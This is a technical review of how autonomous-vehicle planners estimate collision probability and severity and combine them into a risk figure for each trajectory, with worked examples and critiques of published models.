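Better calibration often helped a planner, but not always. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues simulated a small robot crossing recorded crowds, using four prediction models at four locations. Their new training objective improved calibration in 15 of the 16 combinations. The robot reached its goal more often in ten of them and less often in five. The objective also changed the accuracy of the expected positions, so calibration may not account for all the difference.

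The regions can also be corrected after training. Conformal prediction measures a model's errors on data it did not see in training, then makes the regions large enough to reach the intended coverage. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies this method to vehicles on highways, with a separate coverage target for each future time. But this coverage is an average, so a 99% region could contain the vehicle's actual position almost every time on empty roads and miss it much more often at busy junctions. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) aims to make such estimates more reliable across different driving situations. Even a reliable 99% region does not show where the other 1% of positions are, which a planner would need to know to estimate the probability of a rare collision.

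### The limits of the Gaussian shape

The tails of a Gaussian distribution thin out quickly, so a small error in its width has a large effect on the estimated probability of rare events. Suppose a cyclist would have to stray more than 2 metres to one side to be hit, and the model gives the sideways position a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The probability of a collision is then about 1 in 32,000. If the correct standard deviation is 0.6 metres, the probability is about 1 in 2,300, or 14 times as high.

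A single Gaussian also cannot represent two distinct behaviours, such as staying in lane and changing lane. It has one peak, which may fall between the lanes where the car is least likely to be. Tolksdorf and colleagues suggest calculating a collision probability for each behaviour and weighting it by how likely that behaviour is. If a cyclist has a 98% chance of riding straight on, with a collision probability of 0.01%, and a 2% chance of swinging out, with a collision probability of 30%, the total is:

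*0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0061*

Nearly all of the estimated collision probability comes from the chance that the cyclist swings out. If that chance were really 4%, the total would almost double, no matter how precisely the planner had calculated the geometry.

Their method also treats position and heading as independent, although a car that is moving into the next lane has usually turned towards it.

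### Hidden and undetected road users

So far, the planner has had a distribution for every road user, but it has none for those it cannot see, such as a child behind a parked van. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions reported by the robotaxi company Waymo in 2023 and 2024 in which a large vehicle blocked the view. A city bus hid a car, a delivery truck hid a cyclist, and an SUV hid a car turning left. The injuries were minor, and the reports did not assign blame.

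One response is to plan for the worst case. Nyberg and colleagues calculate every position that a hidden but law-abiding road user could reach, and accept a trajectory only if the ego vehicle could still avoid all of them. They tested this by simulating a car approaching the crest of a hill at about 50 km/h, where its view shrank from 50 metres to 15. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds can stop within 15 metres only from about 40 km/h or less.

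They compared three versions of the planner. The first accounted only for visible vehicles and could not stop in time for a stationary car beyond the crest. The second added a safety check at the end of planning, which made the car brake hard near the crest whether or not anything was there. The third accounted for hidden vehicles from the start, so it slowed early and could stop without an emergency intervention. The simulation had only one lane and no steering, so it does not show how well the method would work at a busy junction.

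Worst-case planning doesn't produce a probability that a planner could multiply by severity. It restricts the car as much for a very unlikely hidden pedestrian as for a probable one. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) criticises such methods for often overestimating risk because they ignore normal traffic patterns. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) assumes "phantom" vehicles in the hidden area and uses them to set speed limits for the ego vehicle. Its risk score increases with the length of the hidden area, but it isn't an expected loss either.

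To include hidden road users in an expected loss, a planner needs to estimate how likely they are to be there and to move into the car's path. *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that a pedestrian will emerge from a hidden area, using clues such as the visible cars and pedestrians nearby, and uses that probability to control the car's speed. In simulated streets with randomly placed parked cars and pedestrians, the paper's controller was safer and more comfortable than several controllers that imitated common driving styles.

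Undetected objects in plain view are harder to deal with than hidden ones. The planner can identify the areas its sensors cannot see, but it cannot detect when its perception software has missed a pedestrian in a visible area. That pedestrian adds nothing to the estimated collision probability of any trajectory, so the planner may choose one that would hit them. Geisslinger's collision probabilities leave out detection errors, and Nyberg and colleagues assume that the car detects everything in its line of sight. They suggest treating a small margin of the visible area as hidden, which might help with objects near the edge of the view but not with one directly ahead.

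### Reactions to the ego vehicle

Other road users respond to the ego vehicle. If it starts to merge, the driver behind will often slow down to let it in. A model that predicts the same motion whatever the ego vehicle does will miss this and may overestimate the probability of a collision, so the planner could wait for a gap that never comes. A model can also underestimate the probability if it learned from traffic in which drivers usually made room, because it may predict that a driver will make room when that driver won't.

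In the test cases for their risk estimates, Tolksdorf and colleagues assumed that neither vehicle affected the other's motion. Geisslinger's network accounts for how nearby vehicles have been moving, but it makes its prediction before the planner has chosen a trajectory. Nyberg and colleagues leave predictions that depend on the ego vehicle's actions to future work. A planner that used such predictions would need a separate one for each candidate trajectory, instead of reusing one for all of them.

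## Estimating how severe a collision would be

A planner has to estimate a collision's severity from what its sensors can measure before the impact, mainly the speeds, directions and approximate sizes of the road users involved. Simulating how two cars would crumple would take too long, so the planner uses short formulas. Some use crash records to predict the chance of a serious injury, and others calculate the energy of the impact. The formulas can give very different estimates of how much worse one crash would be than another.

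### Calculating delta-v

Car occupants get hurt because the car's velocity changes abruptly, so engineers measure crash severity by delta-v, the change in velocity that an impact causes. A car that hits a concrete wall at 50 km/h and stops has a delta-v of 50 km/h. If it instead hits an identical parked car and the two move off together at half the speed, its delta-v is 25 km/h. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) describes delta-v as the best available measure of crash severity without sophisticated crash-test equipment. A planner can also estimate delta-v before a crash from the conservation of momentum.

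Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate the delta-v of road user A in a collision with road user B as:

*Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)*

In this formula, *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the relative speed, which equals the difference between the vehicles' speeds when they travel the same way (*α* = 0°) and the sum when they meet head-on (*α* = 180°). The fraction in front is A's share of the relative speed, and this share is larger when B is heavier. The formula assumes that the vehicles do not bounce apart. If they do, both delta-vs are higher.

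Suppose a 1,500 kg car and a 2,500 kg car, each travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h), collide at a right angle. The cosine of 90° is zero, so the relative speed is √(12² + 12²), or about 17.0 m/s. The lighter car's delta-v is 2,500/4,000 of that, about 10.6 m/s, and the heavier car's is 1,500/4,000, about 6.4 m/s. The same crash is therefore more dangerous for the people in the lighter car, which raises a question of fairness outside the scope of the formula.

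The imbalance is far greater when a car hits a pedestrian. If a 1,500 kg car strikes a 75 kg person at 10 m/s, the person's delta-v is about 9.5 m/s and the car's is about 0.5 m/s. A 2,500 kg car would raise the person's delta-v only to 9.7 m/s. A pedestrian's delta-v is therefore nearly the same as the impact speed, whatever the car weighs.

*RACP* uses delta-v itself as the severity, without converting it into a probability of injury. Its formula has the ego vehicle's mass in the numerator, so it gives the other road user's delta-v and does not account for harm to the ego vehicle's own passengers.

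### From delta-v to the chance of a serious injury

Doubling delta-v can much more than double the chance of a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore convert delta-v into harm with a logistic curve, which starts low, rises steeply and levels off near 1:

*H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))*

The curve was fitted to the Crash Report Sampling System, a database of police-reported crashes run by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *H* is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, meaning that a person's most severe injury is rated serious or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The coefficient *c₀* sets how low the curve starts, *c₁* sets how quickly it rises with delta-v, and *c_area* shifts it up or down depending on which part of the vehicle is hit. A separate curve for people not enclosed in a vehicle gives a higher harm at the same delta-v.

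With the invented values *c₀* = 5, *c₁* = 0.25 per m/s and *c_area* = 0, the lighter car's delta-v of 10.6 m/s in the right-angle crash gives a harm of about 0.087. The heavier car's 6.4 m/s gives about 0.032. The lighter car's harm is 2.7 times the heavier car's, while its delta-v is only 1.7 times as high.

Because *H* is a probability, multiplying it by the collision probability gives the chance that the trajectory leads to a serious injury. A 2% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.087 is a 0.17% chance of a serious injury. However, a broken wrist adds nothing to *H* because it falls below the MAIS3+ threshold. A harm of 1 means that a serious injury is certain, so a crash that is certain to break someone's leg badly and one that is certain to kill them both have the same harm value.

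The logistic curve also never reaches zero. With the invented coefficients, a collision with no change in velocity would have a harm of 0.0067. Geisslinger acknowledges this inaccuracy but does not expect it to matter, because two objects at a standstill do not collide. It could still matter for very gentle contacts. If a planner assigns a touch at walking pace a harm of at least 0.0067, a 30% chance of that touch has a risk of at least 0.002, which is more than the risk to the lighter car's occupants from a 2% chance of the right-angle crash.

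Fitting a separate curve for each level of injury can cause other errors. NHTSA publishes logistic curves that predict the chance of each level from delta-v. Every serious injury is also at least minor, so the chance of at least a minor injury can never be lower than the chance of a serious one. But *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* notes that NHTSA's curve for minor injuries fits poorly with the others at delta-vs above 85 km/h. Few planned trajectories would involve such a crash, but a designer who uses a published curve should check the range over which it makes sense.

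A crash between two cars produces two harm values, and there is more than one way to combine them. In an example from *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), one car runs into the back of another. Each car has its own delta-v and its own injury curve, one for frontal impacts and one for rear impacts. The combined figure is the probability that at least one of the two injuries happens:

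*H_combined = 1 − (1 − H_A)(1 − H_B)*

For harms of 0.087 and 0.032, the formula gives 0.116, close to their sum of 0.119. If both harms were 0.8, it would give 0.96, while the sum would be 1.6 expected injuries. The formula suits a limit on how often injuries may occur, which is how the framework uses it. It is less suitable for expected loss, because it counts two injured people as one.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, reuse the two formulas from the model of Geisslinger and colleagues, without refitting them, in a planner that learns by trial and error in simulated traffic. Any error in the original fit carries over to their planner. They also use a simpler measure of severity in training. The planner loses 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, whatever the speed.

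### The energy-based model

Tolksdorf and colleagues base severity on kinetic energy. They divide each vehicle into a front, a centre and a rear, and calculate a severity for each pair of sections that could touch:

*s = w × m_e m_o / (2(m_e + m_o)) × V*

The masses of the ego vehicle and the other vehicle are *m_e* and *m_o*, and *w* is a weight for the type of contact. *V* depends on the two speeds, *v_e* and *v_o*:

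| Type of contact | *V* |
|---|---|
| Head-on | *v_e² + v_o²* |
| Ego vehicle hits the other's side | *v_e²* |
| Other vehicle hits the ego vehicle's side | *v_o²* |
| Ego vehicle runs into the back of the other | *v_e² − v_o²* |
| Other vehicle runs into the back of the ego vehicle | *v_o² − v_e²* |

When the paper later adapts these terms to an uncertain speed, it swaps the two side impacts, apparently by mistake.

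The part of the formula that contains the masses comes from standard mechanics. Multiplied by the square of the relative speed, it gives the energy that two vehicles lose when they collide and stay together. That energy goes into bending metal and injuring people. But the formula's speed terms are not the square of the relative speed, and the difference is large. In the paper's head-on and rear-end simulations, the ego vehicle travels at 15 m/s and the other vehicle at 5 m/s:

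| Speed term | Head-on | Rear-end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolksdorf and colleagues | 15² + 5² = 250 | 15² − 5² = 200 | 1.25 |
| Square of the relative speed | (15 + 5)² = 400 | (15 − 5)² = 100 | 4 |

Based on relative speed, the head-on crash releases four times as much energy as the rear-end crash, but the paper's terms, before weighting, make it only 1.25 times as severe. For two cars of equal mass, the delta-v formula also gives a fourfold difference in energy, because delta-v is 10 m/s in the head-on crash and 5 m/s in the rear-end crash, and energy grows with the square of speed.

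The discrepancy between the paper's term and the squared relative speed is much larger in fast traffic. If a car at 30 m/s touches the back of one at 29 m/s, the squared relative speed is 1, but the paper's term is 30² − 29², or 59. A planner that used the paper's term could swerve or brake hard to avoid a nudge that would probably hurt nobody.

Tolksdorf and colleagues explain that directions of travel are difficult to include without losing the exact formulas that make their method fast. For head-on and rear-end contacts, though, the model lacks only a term for the product of the two speeds. That term also has an exact average when the other vehicle's speed follows a Gaussian distribution, so including it should add little computing time.

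The weights affect the score even more than the speed terms do. A contact between one vehicle's front and the other's centre has a weight of 20, a contact between two fronts has 5, and any other contact has 1. Accident research supports the idea that severity depends on where the vehicles touch, but Tolksdorf and colleagues chose these numbers themselves. Because energy grows with the square of speed, quadrupling the weight has the same effect as doubling the speed. A car that hits a stationary car's door at 25 km/h therefore scores as high as one that hits its front at 50 km/h. A designer would need injury data to justify that equivalence.

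In another simulation, a car drives at 50 km/h into the side of a stationary ego vehicle. The estimated risk is highest when the car hits the middle (121,000), lower at the front (107,000) and lowest at the rear (69,000). The front and rear impacts are mirror images, with the same speeds, masses and uncertainty, so only the weights can account for the difference between them. Because the order of the side impacts is an input to the model, the simulation shows that the software can apply different severities to different contacts, but not which contacts are more dangerous.

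Energy is also a poor guide to the severity of hitting a pedestrian. A 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s loses about 3,600 joules when it strikes a 75 kg person, but 37,500 joules when it strikes an identical parked car. The model would have to weight pedestrians more than ten times as heavily just to treat the two collisions as equally severe. The delta-v model avoids this problem because it estimates the harm to each road user separately and uses a different curve for people outside vehicles.

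### Injury curves for pedestrians

For pedestrians, a planner can estimate harm directly from impact speed, without calculating delta-v. *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) uses 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup truck hit someone aged 16 or over to fit logistic curves for at least moderate injury, at least serious injury, and death. The chance of serious injury or death reached 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h. The chance of death reached 10% at about 50 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h.

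*Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the American research organisation where Monfort and Mueller did the work, gives further values from these curves. A pedestrian hit at 32 km/h has a 46% chance of at least a moderate injury (such as a concussion), an 18% chance of at least a serious one and a 1% chance of dying. At 56 km/h, these figures rise to 86%, 67% and 19%. At 80 km/h, the chance of death exceeds 80%. Cutting the impact speed from 48 to 40 km/h lowers the chance of a serious injury from 50% to 32%, so a planner that brakes a little earlier can reduce this risk by more than a third even if the collision remains just as likely.

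The height of the vehicle's front also affects severity, because a tall front hits an adult in the torso or hip instead of the legs. The table shows the chance of at least a serious injury for the median car in the sample, with a bonnet whose front edge is 75 cm above the ground, and for the median pickup, with a front edge at 109 cm.

| Impact speed | Median car | Median pickup |
|---|---|---|
| 24 km/h | 9% | 11% |
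| 43 km/h | 30% | 62% |
| 56 km/h | 52% | 91% |

At 43 km/h, a planner that used the car's curve for a pickup would underestimate the harm by half. The delta-v formula cannot correct this, because it includes the vehicle's mass, which has little effect on a pedestrian's injuries, but not its height. Height is easy to include because a manufacturer knows its vehicle's shape and can choose the right curve before the vehicle drives. The planner needs no extra information about the pedestrian.

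Vehicle height may also explain why injury curves differ between countries. The American curves reach the same chance of injury at speeds 20% to 40% lower than the curves from German crashes that Lubbe and others published in 2022. When Monfort and Mueller calculated a curve for the median American car alone, it was close to the German one.

Curves from different studies may not measure the same thing. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) fits curves to German records of crashes between cars and bicycles. It puts the chance that a crash is severe or fatal above 20% at an impact speed of 20 km/h and at almost 80% at 60 km/h. But its data have categories only for slight injuries and for severe or fatal ones, not for people who were unhurt. If the records leave those people out, the curve gives the chance of a severe or fatal injury among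 crashes that injured someone. Multiplying that chance by the probability of any collision would then overestimate the risk.

From a sample of 202 crashes, Monfort and Mueller estimate that each extra km/h multiplies the odds of at least a serious injury by 1.10, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 1.13. Over a 20 km/h increase, the odds could grow by a factor of between about 4 and 11.5. The data clearly show that the odds rise with speed, but a planner that chooses between two trajectories with similar risks may be relying on more precision than the data support.

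### Comparing injuries with deaths

A planner can select a different trajectory depending on whether it measures severity by serious injury or by death. Suppose one trajectory has a 5% chance of hitting a pedestrian at 32 km/h, and another has a 1% chance of hitting the same pedestrian at 56 km/h. By the IIHS figures, the chance of at least a serious injury is 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.9% for the slower trajectory and 0.01 × 0.67 = 0.67% for the faster one, so a planner that counts serious injuries selects the faster one. The chance of death is 0.05% for the slower trajectory and 0.19% for the faster one, so a planner that counts only deaths selects the slower one.

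Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. But using a MAIS3+ scale means taking a position, because it gives a death the same weight as any other serious injury, including one that heals within months. In the example, this equal weighting makes the faster trajectory look better.

A planner can instead give each outcome its own loss in a common unit. If a serious but non-fatal injury counts as a tenth of a death (an invented figure), the slower trajectory has an expected loss of 0.05 × (0.17 × 0.1 + 0.01) = 0.00135 deaths. The faster one has an expected loss of 0.01 × (0.48 × 0.1 + 0.19) = 0.00238 deaths, so the slower one is better. The faster one would be better only if a serious injury counted as more than about 38% of a death. Many people who disagree about the exact weight could still agree that it is below 38%.

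Money can serve as the common unit, and governments already use it when they decide which road improvements to fund. The value of a statistical life is the total amount that people would pay for small reductions in their chance of dying that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would pay $14.2 million in total and one fewer of them would die on average.

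The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a version effective from 20 March 2026, values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. In 2016, Noah Goodall used the department's figure for 2014, $9.4 million, to explain how an automated vehicle could weigh risks. The department's method has not changed since 2013, so the increase of about 50% reflects higher prices and real incomes. A planner that still used the old value would give deaths too little weight relative to anything valued at current prices.

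Measuring losses in money makes trade-offs explicit. If a designer values a passenger's time at $20 an hour (again an invented figure), waiting behind a cyclist for 30 seconds costs about 17 cents. At $14.2 million per death, overtaking to save that time would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of killing someone by less than about one in 85 million. Designers can then debate whether that limit is too strict or too lax.

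The value of a statistical life comes from decisions about small risks spread over many people, which are the kind of risks a planner deals with in ordinary traffic. It is not the price of a person, and nobody uses it to decide whether to rescue trapped miners. There is much less support for using it in an emergency where one particular pedestrian will probably die.

### Leaving out age and sex

Age strongly affects how badly a collision injures someone. In Monfort and Mueller's formula, a 30-year-old hit at 40 km/h by a vehicle of average height has about a 25% chance of at least a serious injury, and a 70-year-old has about a 52% chance. Sex made no clear difference in their data, although the sample was too small to rule out an effect. A planner's estimates are therefore noticeably less accurate if it ignores age, but these data give little reason to expect the same for sex.

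Geisslinger and colleagues leave out both, along with measures of quality of life, to comply with ethics committees' recommendations and the law in many countries. A planner that included age would calculate a lower harm for hitting the younger of two pedestrians and would tend to steer towards that person. Excluding age prevents this, but the planner then uses an average harm that is too low for older people and too high for younger adults.

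Monfort and Mueller excluded anyone under 16 because a bonnet that hits an adult's hip may hit a child's head. A planner that applies their curve to every pedestrian would therefore use it for children without evidence that it fits them. Measuring a pedestrian's height might improve the estimate, but height partly reveals age, so a designer would have to decide whether the rule against using age also covers height.

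A similar conflict between accuracy and equal treatment arose over which side of a car is hit. Geisslinger's first fit of the harm model predicted more harm from impacts on the driver's side than on the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. This was reasonable for an average car, but a planner using it would tend to select collisions on the passenger's side, where someone might be sitting. Geisslinger made the two sides symmetrical to prevent this. The planner also cannot detect how many people are in another car, where they sit or what safety equipment it has, so the model treats a full minibus and a van with only a driver alike if their masses and speeds match.

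### Leaving out property damage and later impacts

Geisslinger's harm model ignores property damage because German and European guidelines give clear priority to people. If harm is measured in money, enough property damage can outweigh a danger to life. At $14.2 million per death, a guaranteed $5,000 repair bill counts as much as a chance of about one in 2,800 of killing someone. A planner that minimised the total would accept a slightly smaller chance than that of killing someone to avoid the repair. Counting only injuries rules this out, but it also means that scraping an empty parked car adds almost nothing to the risk, so the planner needs a separate reason to avoid it.

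Both the delta-v model and the energy model describe a single impact between two road users, but real crashes often continue after the first impact. Monfort and Mueller note that a tall vehicle is more likely to throw a pedestrian forwards onto the road, where it may then run them over. A car may also push another into oncoming traffic. Injury records usually cover the whole crash, so a curve fitted to them includes the average effect of later impacts. The curve cannot show that pushing a cyclist towards a grass verge is less dangerous than pushing them towards a lorry. To include that difference, a planner would have to predict where everyone ends up after the first impact, which is much harder than predicting the impact itself.

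### Bias in police-reported data

Crashes reported to the police are more likely to involve a serious injury than unreported ones, so injury rates calculated from police records are too high. Suppose 10 of 1,000 gentle collisions cause a serious injury, and the police record 400 of the collisions, including all 10 of those. The true chance of a serious injury is 1%, but the rate in the records is 2.5%. This bias is probably much smaller for violent crashes, because few of them go unreported.

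An error of this kind narrows the estimated difference in harm between mild and severe collisions, so the planner behaves more like one that considers only probability. In the earlier example of a van backing into the road, overestimating the harm of the braking collision by a factor of 2.5 would make steering onto the verge look safer than braking.

Monfort and Mueller tried to correct for the excess of severe crashes in their sample. They estimated how common each injury level is among pedestrian crashes nationally, then gave the overrepresented levels less weight when fitting the curves. This should remove much of the bias, but their national figures for nonfatal injuries come from the Crash Report Sampling System, which also contains only crashes reported to the police. Their sample also came mainly from urban areas, so the curves may fit rural roads less well.

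The injury grades are another source of error. American police reports grade injuries on a five-letter scale, from K for killed to O for no apparent injury. An officer at the roadside may miss internal bleeding or mistake a minor wound for a serious one. Monfort and Mueller had to convert the national figures from this scale to MAIS grades with an NHTSA procedure. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted their harm model to the same database, so their MAIS3+ values probably depend on a similar conversion.

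## Combining probability and severity into one figure for each trajectory

After estimating collision probabilities and harms, a planner has a pair of numbers for every road user at every moment of each trajectory. To rank trajectories by risk, it has to reduce each trajectory's pairs to one figure. Some common shortcuts produce a figure that is not the expected loss.

### When probability and harm are linked

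Suppose the ego vehicle is about to pull out in front of a car that is equally likely to be slow or fast. If the car is slow, the collision probability is 0.02 and the harm 0.01. If it is fast, they are 0.10 and 0.20. The expected harm is the average of the two products:

*0.5 × 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0101*

Averaging the probabilities (0.06) and the harms (0.105) separately, then multiplying the two averages, gives 0.0063, which is 38% too low. The result is too low because separate averages ignore that the fast car is both more likely to hit the ego vehicle and more harmful if it does. The difference of 0.0038 is the covariance of probability and harm, which measures how much they rise and fall together.

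The shortcut can also overestimate the expected harm. If the fast car would probably clear the junction before the ego vehicle arrived, the collision probabilities might be 0.10 for the slow car and 0.02 for the fast one. The expected harm would then be 0.0025, but the shortcut would still give 0.0063. A constant correction therefore can't fix the shortcut.

Integrating severity over the collision states avoids the error because it multiplies each state's severity by that state's probability before summing. Multiplying two averages also works if the second is the average harm *given that a collision happens*. In the original example, five out of six collisions involve the fast car, so this average is 1/6 × 0.01 + 5/6 × 0.20, or about 0.168. Multiplying it by 0.06 gives the correct 0.0101.

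The integral helps only if its probability distribution includes the link between the chance of a collision and its severity. In their 2026 risk estimate, Tolksdorf and colleagues treat the other vehicle's speed, like its heading, as independent of its position. They average the severity over the possible speeds, then weight it by the probability of contact. Their method captures how severity depends on where the vehicles touch, but not how the chance of contact depends on speed. A planner could recover much of that second link by estimating the risk separately for a slow car and a fast one, then averaging the two. *RACP* takes a similar approach to the later part of each plan, where it assesses risk separately for each manoeuvre the other driver might intend.

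### From many moments to one number

The next step is to combine the risks at successive moments. The table shows an invented trajectory with three time steps.

| Time step | Collision probability | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.4 | 0.012 |

The maximum risk is 0.012 and the sum is 0.024. Geisslinger and colleagues use the maximum, because the collision probabilities for one road user at successive moments are not independent. Li and Okhrin do the same. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) uses a discounted sum, which gives later moments less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the sum in the example falls to about 0.021.

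*RACP* discounts the risks and then takes the maximum. A factor of 0.8 would reduce the third risk to 0.0077 and the second to 0.008, so the second step would determine the result even though the third has the higher risk before discounting. Discounting makes some sense, since distant predictions are less reliable and the planner will have chances to change course. But it also gives a severe collision less weight only because it is a second or two away.

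The maximum and the sum can lead to different choices. Suppose one trajectory has a single dangerous moment with a risk of 0.012, and another has two moments with a risk of 0.010 each. The second trajectory has the lower maximum, but the first has the lower sum, 0.012 against 0.020. The sum is right if the two moments are separate encounters with different cars, but it counts the same risk twice if both moments belong to one possible collision.

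The maximum risk can also occur at a physically impossible moment. In simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the vehicles pass through each other, and the risk continues to rise after first contact. At first contact, the risk on their energy-based scale was 200,000 in the head-on case and 150,000 in the rear-end case, so the head-on risk was a third higher. The maximum values were 330,000 and 310,000, a difference of only 6%. A planner that used the maximum would therefore rate the two collisions as almost equally risky, largely because of overlaps that real vehicles could not reach.

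### Counting the same collision more than once

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a broken-down car is in the ego vehicle's lane, and the planned trajectory would overlap with it for ten time steps. Adding the 5% collision probability at each step gives 50%, although the true chance of a collision is 5%. Halving the length of the time steps would double the sum to 100%. A discounted sum has the same weakness. A planner can still use either sum to rank trajectories if it always uses the same time steps, but neither gives the expected number of injuries.

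For collisions that are independent of one another, the chance of at least one is:

*P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

Each bracket is the chance of avoiding one collision, and their product is the chance of avoiding them all. For the broken-down car, the formula gives a collision probability of 40% with ten steps and 99.4% with a hundred. Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi point out in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) that the result tends towards 100% as the steps get finer, so every path would seem certain to end in a collision.

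The right assumption depends on the obstacle. Independence is reasonable for falling debris, because a vehicle that has just avoided one rock faces a fresh chance of being hit a moment later. A pillar in an uncertain position does not move, so the correct method is to calculate once how likely it is to be anywhere on the ground the vehicle will cover. For a boat crossing a minefield, the calculation counts only the area that the boat newly covers at each step. Another car in traffic fits none of these cases exactly, because it moves and its future position becomes less certain, but its current position is still strong evidence of where it will be in a tenth of a second.

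Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, found that adding or multiplying the collision probabilities from separate moments could give results several times too high or too low, even in simple examples. *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) notes that these methods miss collisions between time steps, which can make their estimates too low. For example, two cars driving towards each other at 50 km/h each close about 14 metres in half a second. If each car is 4.5 metres long, they overlap for only 9 of those metres, so a planner that checks every half second could miss a head-on crash.

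Janson and colleagues instead simulate many complete runs and count each run that ends in a collision once. To estimate risk, a planner could record the harm at first contact in each run and average it over all runs, including those without a collision. This avoids double counting and preserves the link between speed and harm, but it needs many samples when collisions are rare.

Survival analysis, a method for studying the time until an event, is less demanding. *Optimization of Velocity Ramps with Survival Analysis for Intersection Merge-Ins* (2023) multiplies the event's probability at each future moment by its damage and by the chance that nothing has ended the trajectory earlier. If the probabilities in the table are chances of a new collision given no earlier one, the risk is:

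*0.002 + 0.98 × 0.010 + 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.012 ≈ 0.023*

The method also includes a constant "escape rate" for actions that would prevent the collision, so distant risks count less even when nothing dangerous comes before them. This discount represents the chance that someone reacts in time. *Online and Predictive Warning System for Forced Lane Changes using Risk Maps* (2023) uses the same approach to add the risk of losing control in a bend to the risk of a collision. However, survival analysis alone doesn't solve the problem of the broken-down car, because the total still climbs far above 5% if the planner treats every moment of overlap as a new 5% chance.

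### Several road users

Combining risks across road users is simpler, because expected losses add. If a trajectory has a risk of 0.012 for a cyclist and 0.008 for a pedestrian, the total expected harm is 0.020, whether or not the two collisions are independent. However, each risk must account for what might happen earlier. *Parallel Multi-Hypothesis Algorithm for Criticality Estimation in Traffic and Collision Avoidance* (2020) assumes that a collision can occur only if none has occurred before it. If a trajectory has a 10% chance of hitting a car and would later have a 20% chance of hitting a cyclist, the probability of hitting the cyclist falls to 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. This is reasonable if the first impact stops the vehicle, but it underestimates the risk if the vehicle could carry on towards the cyclist.

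Independence matters when the planner calculates the chance that at least one collision causes a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues apply the formula for independent collisions to the ego vehicle's risks and compare the result with a limit. As with the combined harm of two cars, the result is close to the sum of the risks when they are small and well below it when they are large.

*RACP* takes the maximum over road users as well as over time, which can produce a poor ranking. Suppose one trajectory passes five cyclists with a risk of 0.008 each and another passes one cyclist with a risk of 0.010. *RACP*'s measure rates the first as less risky, although that trajectory's expected harm is four times as high.

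Other planners divide the total risk by the number of road users. Geisslinger and colleagues do this so that the range of their scores doesn't depend on how many people are nearby, and Tolksdorf and colleagues also use an average. Averaging doesn't change how trajectories rank by risk, but it changes the weight of risk relative to progress and comfort. If a pedestrian is the only other road user, a risk of 0.01 enters the score as 0.01. If there are also nine distant cars that are in no danger, it enters as 0.001. The planner would then accept ten times as much danger to the pedestrian for the same gain in progress, unless the designer adjusted the weights.

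### Kaplan and Garrick's objection

Even a correctly calculated expected loss hides the difference between frequent small losses and rare disasters. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, call it misleading to define risk as probability "times" consequence and prefer probability "and" consequence. They define risk as a complete list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. Sorting the list by severity gives a risk curve, which shows the probability of losing at least any given amount. The expected loss is the mean of that curve, and they think a single number can't convey the whole curve.

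TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* treats expected value as one of several measures that an analyst can calculate from such a list. An analyst studying a reactor can show decision-makers the whole risk curve, but a vehicle's planner must choose a trajectory itself, several times a second. If one trajectory's curve is lower at every level of loss, the planner can choose that trajectory. If the curves cross, it needs a rule for weighing common losses against rare ones.

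Compare a 10% chance of losing 1 with a 0.01% chance of losing 1,000. Both have an expected loss of 0.1, but other measures distinguish between them:

| Measure | 10% chance of losing 1 | 0.01% chance of losing 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Value at risk, worst 1% | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 0.01% | 1 | 1,000 |
| Expected squared loss | 0.1 | 100 |

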